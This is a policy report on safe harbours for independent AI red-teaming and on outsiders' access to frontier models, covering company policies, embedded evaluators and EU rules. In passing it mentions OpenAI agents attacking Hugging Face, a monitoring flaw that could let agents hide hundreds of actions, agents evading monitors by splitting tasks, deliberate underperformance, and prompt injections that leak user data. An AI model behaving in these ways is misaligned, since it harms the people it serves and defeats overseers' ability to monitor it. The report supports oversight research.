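Longpre and colleagues drafted wording that companies could adopt. In the legal promise, the company treats good-faith research as authorised under US computer crime law and agrees not to sue researchers for bypassing technical protections. It also waives any of its terms that would forbid the research. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

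In return, researchers must test only the systems the company has opened to them, and must not disrupt the service or deliberately access other people's data. If a fault exposes such data, they must stop, report it and delete any copies. They must also report faults promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The most important condition is that the company can't be the sole judge of whether someone acted in good faith, because it could otherwise withdraw protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it.

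Under the *technical* promise, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and restores any it wrongly suspends. It also agrees not to restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests.

To keep this promise, a company needs a way to tell researchers from criminals. The paper suggests letting universities, nonprofits or public bodies approve researchers and give them access keys that the company can trace. The approving body would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. The paper suggests starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme through which AI companies already give researchers computing credits. Meta had used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary.

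A company that wanted to keep control of access could instead publish its criteria, give reasons for its decisions and let an independent reviewer hear appeals. In the paper's sketch of this process, researchers would register their names, institution, topic and timetable before they started. If the company's systems then flagged an account, staff would look for a registration and check whether the institution was recognised, whether the prompts fitted the plan and whether the researcher had followed the disclosure rules. The company could suspend any account without a registration. A registered researcher could appeal and might get a decision within 30 days.

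A weakness of this scheme is that Southen might have failed the affiliation check, since he is an artist and the paper lists no institution for him. A nonprofit could have vouched for him, but only if the company had accepted that nonprofit as a partner. Journalists and hobbyists would have the same problem.

### The open letter

Over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter released alongside the paper in March 2024, according to Stanford HAI. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes its two requests. The letter asked for a legal safe harbour for research that follows established disclosure rules. It also asked for independent reviewers to assess researchers' applications, so that companies would not choose their own evaluators.

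Leading AI companies had already promised something similar at the White House in July 2023, when they pledged to encourage outsiders to find and report problems in their systems. Almost a year later, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists argued that few had kept the pledge, because they rewarded reports of security flaws but rarely protected safety research. The memo came from the campaign for a safe harbour, but the 2024 comparison supports its point about protection.

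### What companies promise now

In February 2025, Klyman, Longpre and their co-authors at Stanford HAI found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. The latest terms from OpenAI and Anthropic differ mainly in whether they cover research on a model's behaviour.

In July 2024, OpenAI's bug bounty rules included safe harbour protection for "model issues research conducted in accordance with this policy". OpenAI asked people to report such issues through a separate form and did not pay for them, although it might occasionally reward academic research on model safety. In June 2026, OpenAI's page on reporting security flaws still referred researchers to the bug bounty rules for detailed guidelines.

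OpenAI launched a separate Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It covers some dangers that are not conventional security holes, such as hidden instructions that make an AI agent leak its user's information. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. The company will also consider reports on how to evade an account ban. General jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI occasionally runs private programmes on jailbreaks for particular harms. In the announcement, OpenAI makes no promise about lawsuits or researchers' accounts. Its older security programme had rewarded 409 reports since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

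Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, is narrower. It covers technical flaws in the company's websites and systems, and excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the policy. It says it welcomes reports of jailbreaks at a separate email address, but its legal promise is for research on those technical flaws, so people who report jailbreaks have no clear protection under the policy.

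Anthropic's policy has features that a broader safe harbour could use. The company says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its rules, and that it will never try to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. If it changes the policy, the old version still applies to flaws that researchers have already disclosed.

The table shows each company's terms as of the date given. The appeals information comes from the 2024 comparison, so a company may have added or dropped an appeals process since then.

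| Company | Research covered | Legal promise | Protection for accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (July 2024) | Security faults and "model issues research" | Safe harbour for research that follows the policy | Appeals process |
| Anthropic (February 2025) | Security faults only | No legal action if Anthropic decides the research was in good faith | No promise in the policy; no appeals process found |
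| Google (March 2024) | Security faults, through a bug bounty | None in the comparison | No appeals process found |
| Meta (March 2024) | Security and privacy faults, including leaks of Llama 2's training data | Safe harbour at Meta's sole discretion | No appeals process found |
| Cohere (March 2024) | Adversarial attacks, if the tester reports forbidden output | None stated explicitly | No appeals process found |
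| Midjourney (March 2024) | None | None | Appeals process |
| Inflection (March 2024) | None | None | Appeals process |

Google's position in 2024 is less certain than the table suggests. Eight of the paper's authors wrote in a blog post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Google did offer legal protection for security research. On either account, the protection did not cover research on harmful output. In 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave found the same gap at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI.

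### HackerOne's framework

A small company may not have the lawyers to write its own safe harbour, and testers may not have time to study a different one for every company. On 20 January 2026, the bug bounty platform HackerOne (2026) announced a standard version, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which its customers can adopt. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for customers, says the standard version covers tests of model behaviour, unintended outputs and ways around safeguards. It therefore fits the work of AI red-teamers much better than a policy limited to security holes.

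Companies that adopt the framework make four commitments:

- They recognise good-faith AI research as *authorised*. This goes further than agreeing not to sue, because it also helps a tester answer a claim that they entered the system without permission.
- They agree not to take *legal action* over the research.
- They grant a limited exemption from *terms of service* that would otherwise forbid it. Without this exemption, a company could authorise the research in one document and prohibit it in another.
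- They support the researcher if a *third party* brings a claim over research the company authorised.

The framework applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. Adopting it doesn't change which of those systems are open for testing, so a company could display HackerOne's safe harbour badge while keeping its main chatbot out of scope. The announcement contains no specific commitment on suspended accounts. A tester could argue that the exemption from the terms rules out suspending their account for a jailbreak, but an automated system might still do it, and the framework as announced doesn't include a way to appeal.

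HackerOne's guide also sets out principles for a good safe harbour. Protection should apply from the start of the research, even if the researcher agrees to the company's rules only when submitting a report. The company shouldn't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and both sides should look to accepted practice if they disagree. The company also shouldn't withdraw protection retroactively. These principles address the main objection to Anthropic's and Meta's wording.

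The definition of good faith can matter as much as who decides whether a researcher met it. HackerOne's definition of good-faith security research requires testers to avoid harming individuals or the public. IBM's policy for security researchers (IBM, 2025) also requires them to avoid harming IBM. An AI company that used IBM's wording might argue that an embarrassing finding had harmed it.

HackerOne's announcement did not name any company that had adopted the AI framework. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic had adopted the framework. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but companies must opt in to the AI version. Once a company has turned the AI version on, only HackerOne's staff can turn it off.

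Uptake of the older version, introduced in 2022, suggests that adoption may be slow. Pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found that 171 of the 590 HackerOne programmes visible to its account, or 29 per cent, had adopted it. It also found that 131 programmes banned automated tools, which could be a problem for testers who generate attacks with another model. Pwnkit makes an automated hacking tool and hasn't published the underlying data, so these figures are only a rough guide.

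### A criminal who claims to be a researcher

A legal safe harbour gives little new protection to criminals who try to use it. Longpre and colleagues argue that the protection depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud, or kept it secret to sell it, would not have met the conditions.

This reply is less convincing for account suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to suspend someone while they are still sending prompts. A criminal who claimed to be testing the model could gain days of extra access while staff investigated the claim.

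Registering researchers in advance would reduce the problem. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts in a month, 50 of which belong to researchers. If anyone can claim to be a researcher after being flagged, staff may have to investigate 10,000 claims. If all 50 researchers have registered and nobody else has, the company can suspend the other 9,950 accounts at once and examine only 50. A few criminals might get through registration, but the company would know which institution had approved them.

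A company can also protect a researcher's account without turning off its safeguards. For example, it could let a registered researcher keep looking for biological jailbreaks while its filters still blocked the dangerous answers they detected.

### A third party who sues

A company can give up only its own right to sue. A film studio could still sue a tester who gets an image generator to reproduce its characters, and a shop could still sue one who gets an AI agent to overload its website. Testers of AI agents are especially exposed to such lawsuits because agents often work through other companies' services. OpenAI tells participants in its safety bounty to obey third parties' terms when they test the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools.

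The open letter asked for a safe harbour that would "indemnify" researchers, which usually means covering their losses. The paper's model wording promises much less, since the company only has to make it known that the researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne's framework promises support, but its announcement doesn't say that this includes paying for a lawyer.

The software platform GitHub has a more practical rule for security reports. Before it passes details of a report to an affected company, it tells the researcher and gets the company's commitment not to sue. It reveals the researcher's identity only with their written permission. AI companies could adopt the same rule for jailbreaks that affect several models, though it wouldn't protect the researcher if another affected company learned of the test some other way.

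### A prosecutor

Longpre and colleagues say that their legal safe harbour covers only civil claims. But a company's authorisation can still help in a criminal case, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove unauthorised access if the owner had clearly allowed the test. Authorisation wouldn't help someone who had made illegal images.

A company can also agree not to report people to the police. GitHub, for instance, says it won't notify law enforcement about accidental or good-faith breaches of its bounty policy.

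Governments would have to change their policies or laws to give testers more certainty. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that HackerOne had asked the US Justice Department to explain how its 2022 policy on security research applies to AI. HackerOne presents its framework partly as a way to build the case for official protection, much as security researchers did before 2022.

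### A tester with no account to lose

People who test an open-weight model on their own computers don't need a technical safe harbour, because the developer can't suspend them. A legal safe harbour could still help if the licence forbids part of the test. For example, Meta could promise researchers who report what they find that it won't enforce Llama 4's ban on removing safeguards.

A safe harbour for open-weight models should explicitly mention downloaded and modified copies. HackerOne's framework covers AI systems that the company adopting it "owned or controlled". It is unclear whether this includes a copy on someone else's machine, because the developer may own rights in the model but no longer controls that copy. Even with that wording, the developer's promise wouldn't bind another company that had fine-tuned the model and released its own version under additional terms.

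For models under Apache 2.0, there is little for a developer to waive.

### Do companies choose their own critics?

Companies often invite selected researchers to test their systems instead of protecting everyone who does so. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI commissions each exercise for its Red Teaming Network and decides which members to involve, and some members may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI also has a programme that gives researchers credits to use its models. Anthropic had a limited early-access programme in 2024.

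Critics object that a company can pick people who are unlikely to embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to join its programmes. Some applicants never heard back, and others might be rejected without a reason. Longpre and colleagues don't show that OpenAI deliberately favoured friendly researchers, and they suggest that too few staff and a backlog of applications may explain part of the problem. But if the company doesn't publish its criteria, rejected applicants can't tell whether favouritism or a lack of staff was the reason.

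Companies can reply that they have to choose testers because they can't give an unreleased model to everyone who asks, and they need to know who is handling dangerous material. Selected testers may also get earlier or deeper access, or free credits, which a safe harbour doesn't provide. Longpre and colleagues call programmes for selected testers laudable but don't regard them as a substitute for independent research.

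The companies' argument is convincing for unreleased models but much weaker for a chatbot that anyone can use. Criminals can already send it prompts without applying to a programme, so requiring honest testers to apply mainly delays the people who would report a fault. Companies could keep selecting testers for confidential systems while protecting anyone who follows published rules on released systems. Independent reviewers would help with the selection, provided the company didn't choose them all.

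### Permission without knowledge

A safe harbour lets outsiders test a system, but it doesn't give them the developer's prompt sets, graders or records of past failures. A promise not to sue also doesn't help testers work out why a chatbot refused a request. The model itself may have declined, a filter may have caught the prompt, or the app may have cut off the reply. Longpre and colleagues point out that outsiders have difficulty telling these apart.

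Safe harbours could still help knowledge spread among outsiders. Researchers who now share a method only with friends might publish it after the agreed delay, and others could then learn from it or find mistakes in it. Nobody has shown how large this effect would be, and Longpre and colleagues call for more empirical study of the benefits and the risk of misuse. For example, researchers could compare how many independent studies of OpenAI's models appeared before and after its policy change in January 2024 with the numbers for companies that kept narrower rules.

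## How can outsiders be let into a company's systems?

A safe harbour protects people who test what any customer can already use. Outsiders can examine unreleased models, training records and internal monitoring only if the company lets them in. When it does, it usually signs a contract with an assessor it has chosen. The assessor may get a special connection to the model or become an *embedded evaluator*, who works inside the company with access to its internal systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced embedded evaluators in autumn 2026, on very different terms.

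### Three levels of access

"Access" to a model can mean sending it prompts for four days or studying its training data for a month. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes access along three dimensions: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

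*Model access* has three levels. Black-box access, the lowest, can give evaluators more than customers get. They may be able to test a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse requests, read the model's written reasoning (its *chain of thought*) and switch filters off. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access adds the rest of the internals, including gradients.

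*Information* covers the training data, how the company deploys the model, its internal test results and its safeguards. A company can disclose each in more or less detail. With internal tests, for example, it might only confirm that its results don't contradict the evaluator's, or share full reports and red-team transcripts.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. NPR reported that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but got four, and had to narrow its assessment.

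Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels.

*Access Level 1* gives evaluators black-box access, basic information and at least 20 business days. They can find obvious jailbreaks and roughly measure what the model can do without its refusals. The chain of thought can show whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it or was deliberately underperforming. But evaluators can easily miss a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, because they can't try every input.

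*Access Level 2* adds grey-box access and a detailed description of the company's own tests. Evaluators can fine-tune the model, which can bring out abilities that prompts didn't reveal. They can also see how a filter scored each prompt, so they can tell which prompts nearly got past it and decide what to reword.

Seeing a model's answer probabilities also makes results more precise. Suppose a model has a 70 per cent chance of answering each of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. If an evaluator asks each question once, random variation gives the score a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Reducing that to one point would take 2,100 replies, or 21 per question. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read the 70 per cent directly from them after asking each question once. This works only if the model answers immediately, since a model that reasons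 first may reason differently each time.

*Access Level 3* adds white-box access and full internal reports and transcripts, and gives evaluators more than 20 business days. They can search the model's internal states for signs of deception, use gradients to find attacks, and check the company's published claims against the original records. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. The evidence that white-box access reveals more comes from open-weight models.

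More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for less of another. A full description of the training data won't reliably reveal a backdoor that requires white-box methods to detect, and an evaluator with only a week may not have time to read hundreds of internal documents.

Deeper access also carries risks for the company. For example, researchers have used output probabilities to work out details of a model's size and structure. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving evaluators temporary accounts. They consider Level 2 "clearly within reach". They relied on public information, so they may have underestimated the access companies already give some evaluators.

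The levels describe tests of a model, but some faults are in the systems around it. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, one flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Even white-box access to the model wouldn't have revealed this flaw, because it was in the monitoring software.

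### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October and, according to CNA, is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may dispute in public. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

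Only METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers and office space. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. SecureBio is in the first tier. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced. NPR reported around the end of September that Faculty's staff would have employee-like access, but Anthropic said in October that its partnerships with organizations other than METR were at an early stage and more limited.

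OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and the newsletter writer thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with a longer assessment planned for early 2027. Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internal states, will help monitor and debug training runs.

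| Arrangement | What the assessor sees | Contact with staff | Publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR (third tier) | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto for Anthropic | Narrow categories only; METR may dispute them publicly |
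| Anthropic and SecureBio (first tier) | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Unclear | Needs Anthropic's approval | Unclear |
| Anthropic and Faculty (tier unclear) | Less than METR; the work includes model evaluations and adversarial tests | Unclear | More limited rights than METR's | Unclear |
| OpenAI and METR | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Unclear | Allowed after redaction | Confidential information |
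| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models, alignment tests, results and safety documents | Pre-approved researchers | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI | Confidential information |
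| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals during training runs | Unclear | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Confidential information |

The limits on what Apollo can use from conversations matter most when an employee knows something that isn't in the records. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn that the monitor had been off.

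### The fight over publication

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to two unnamed people quoted in the Indian Express article *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, one of them said, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators.

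Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could choose their own methods, reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

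OpenAI had kept more control than that earlier in the year. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. After the summer test of its monitoring, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose those redactions.

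The companies' main concern is that evaluators could take trade secrets to a competitor. They have discussed having their employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. These risks justify protecting model architecture and customer data, but not letting a company approve an evaluator's conclusions.

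When a company withholds evidence from the public, outside reviewers can still tell readers how their conclusions are affected. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. It states that the companies made no redactions important to METR's conclusions beyond those the report notes. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines an Anthropic report, METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence. METR had seen five passages that were left out of the public version, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. Readers can see where they are relying on METR's word, though they still can't check the hidden evidence themselves.

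A company can influence an outside report even without a veto over it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, researchers from METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones.

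The researchers changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

Evaluators depend on the companies in other ways. NPR reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies but gets free use of their models, and has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

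### Is it "employee-like access"?

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. She also says none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can point out what outsiders have overlooked.

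Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. thezvi thinks the four organisations are good choices and the work is worthwhile, but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may be true of the particular systems each assessor is examining, but an assessor who can't read internal messages or speak freely to staff will find it difficult to come across problems outside those systems, as employees can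 outside their own projects.

METR had asked for broader terms on 14 October, proposing that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also said that researchers running independent experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged that its agreement covers less than METR's proposal for an alignment assessment. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions, including protection from retaliation.

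OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers has made staff interviews a more sensitive subject. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that the company confirmed on 1 October that it had parted with three people, saying they had handled sensitive information outside its procedures, including in work that involved an outside evaluation organisation. OpenAI didn't name them, but the *Wall Street Journal* identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The three later published a letter about their dismissal.

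Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. In Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. The letter says Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests.

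OpenAI denies this. It says the three broke clear rules and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The initial reports didn't identify the allegedly leaked information or the organisation that received it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Outsiders therefore know that the three were dismissed, but not whether they shared anything they shouldn't have. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell assessors. A written rule on what staff may share, with protection for anyone who follows it, would reduce their fear of being dismissed.

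### When both sides have something to hide

Even a company that trusts its evaluators has secrets, and the evaluators may not want the company to see their tests. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the *mutual privacy problem*. A privacy problem exists when the evaluator needs something from the model's owner that the owner wants to hide. It becomes mutual when the owner also needs something the evaluator wants to hide.

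An evaluator may want to know whether a model saw the test questions during training. To find out, someone has to compare the company's training data with the evaluator's questions, but each side wants to keep its material secret. Running the test can also reveal the questions to the company, since they normally go to its servers. When OpenAI's o3 took the reasoning test ARC-AGI, the test's makers used a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their most closely guarded set.

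Evaluators also need to know which model they tested. A company could submit a cautious version for evaluation and release a more useful one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version a unique label that reveals nothing about how the model works. Evaluators would still need a way to check that the company used the label honestly.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, called a *secure enclave*, that even the computer's owner can't normally read. An evaluation could work like this:

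1. The company and the evaluator agree on a program that runs the test, grades the replies and outputs only a score.
2. The processor loads the program and produces a signed fingerprint of it, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the agreed program. The company then sends its encrypted model and the evaluator its encrypted questions.
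4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases the score.

The company never sees the evaluator's questions, and the evaluator never sees the model's weights. The program can also output a fingerprint of the weights, which the evaluator can later compare with the released model's fingerprint.

Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and check the program carefully, because a badly written one could leak the questions along with the score. Charnock and colleagues add that current enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. The set-up is harder for a large model, which needs protected memory across many processors.

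### Encrypted computation

Another approach uses mathematics to keep the data secret. With one method, an evaluator can learn which test questions appear in the training data without either side showing its list. The two sides convert each question or training passage to a number. Each side then scrambles the numbers by raising them to a secret power and keeping the remainder after dividing by an agreed prime number.

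Suppose the prime is 23, the evaluator's secret power is 3 and the company's is 7. The evaluator scrambles a question numbered 5 into 10, because 5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23. The company then scrambles the 10 into 14. If the same question is in the training data, the company scrambles its 5 into 17, and the evaluator scrambles the 17 into 14. The results match because the order of the two scramblings doesn't matter. With a prime hundreds of digits long, neither side can feasibly reverse the other's scrambling. The method finds only exact matches, so it would miss a reworded question.

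Running a whole model on encrypted questions is much harder. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The evaluator encrypts a question, the company's computers process it without decrypting it, and the evaluator decrypts the reply. But a language model does billions of calculations for each word, and encryption makes each one slower. If it made them 10,000 times slower, for example, a reply that normally takes one second would take almost three hours. Charnock and colleagues say privacy tools need to handle large computations more efficiently before companies can rely on them at scale.

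A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a result came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. The company publishes a fingerprint of the model, then supplies a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced the answers. This would expose a company that had swapped versions, but it doesn't by itself hide the evaluator's questions from the company.

### Trusted intermediaries and early pilots

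A simpler option is for a third party that both sides trust to run the evaluator's questions on a copy of the company's model and return only the score. If the company won't hand over a copy, the questions still have to go to its servers.

MLCommons plans for the possibility that its test prompts may leak. Its AILuminate benchmark is privately administered and has reserve sets of prompts that can replace those in use, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

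The technical methods have also had early trials. MINT Research describes one with a confidential biosecurity benchmark, in which the secure computation took just over a minute. This is promising for small, fixed tests, but preparing the software and agreeing on what it may output take additional time. Three Google DeepMind researchers have written of a similar arrangement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for evaluations by governments.

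If a company can't see an evaluator's prompts, it can't tell whether the evaluator is misusing a model that has no safeguards, and it can't learn from a successful attack unless the evaluator describes it afterwards. Automated checks inside the enclave could stop some misuse, but they would also block legitimate attacks unless the company and the evaluator agreed on exceptions.

Red-teaming is harder to automate than a fixed test because red-teamers adapt to each reply. An enclave could let them see the replies without revealing the weights or prompts. But these methods can't replace embedded evaluators who read internal documents or question engineers, because much of what those evaluators learn comes from following up on unexpected answers.

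### Does inside knowledge reach testers of open-weight models?

So far, most red-teaming expertise that leaves the companies seems to go to a small number of specialist organisations. METR, for instance, has worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and its spring pilot also covered Google and Meta. Its staff can apply what they learned at one company to the next, which is why companies worry about leaks. NPR reports that the field has only a few dozen organisations. A university team that tests open-weight models gets only what those organisations and the companies choose to publish, and the agreements between them prevent the release of much of the detail the team could use.

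Some of this knowledge already reaches outsiders. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free toolkit that works on any language model. One model acts out scenarios that might lead the target model to deceive people or help with harmful requests, and another grades the transcripts. Outsiders can therefore run a tool that Anthropic has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) contains lessons on designing evaluations. METR reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on its open-weight gpt-oss models and published a summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's response.

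These examples are mostly tools and general advice, which companies can share without revealing much about their systems. Records of real failures are harder to share, but some of what assessors learn from them could be useful elsewhere. For example, if an agent evaded a monitor by splitting a task into harmless-looking steps, the assessor could build a test for that trick and release the test once the company had fixed the monitor. Future contracts could give assessors the right to publish such tests after an agreed delay.

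Apollo's reports will show how much OpenAI's current terms let an assessor share, since Apollo has promised to describe its methods as well as its conclusions. If the description is detailed enough, a university could repeat some of the tests on an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. It couldn't repeat Apollo's study of whether training encouraged a model to work against its developers, because the download doesn't include the necessary training records.

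## What do laws require companies to open to outsiders?

Most AI safety laws make companies accountable to regulators, the public or auditors the companies hire, and few give independent researchers any rights. A *duty to be audited* requires a company to let an assessor examine its safety procedures. A *duty to publish* requires it to release documents to the public. A *right of access* lets researchers who meet certain conditions obtain data or use a system. Illinois has adopted an audit duty, California and New York rely mainly on publication, and the EU comes closest to a right of access for people who test AI models.

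### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must carry out and document adversarial tests, but the Act itself doesn't require them to use outside testers. The Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, but outside researchers can get access this way only if the Commission appoints them.

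Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, as well as testing it themselves. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The company picks the evaluators. It can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

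The chapter also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for judging applications, and they can't train on the evaluators' prompts without permission.

Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing the results. This legal and technical safe harbour applies if evaluators don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and if they follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The Code's terms are better than those of the biology bounties, whose participants may be unable to discuss a jailbreak even after it is fixed.

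These promises protect only the evaluators a company accepts. They also cover only systemic risks, mainly weapons, hacking, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so someone testing for bias or bad medical advice might not qualify.

The Code calls for "appropriate" access but is vague about how much is enough. Charnock and colleagues note that "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they match these standards to their own three levels of access. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access might be needed for a large jump in ability, and white-box access might suit a model whose release depends on the results. This is their interpretation, and the Commission could adopt another.

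Signatories send their safety framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. They have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

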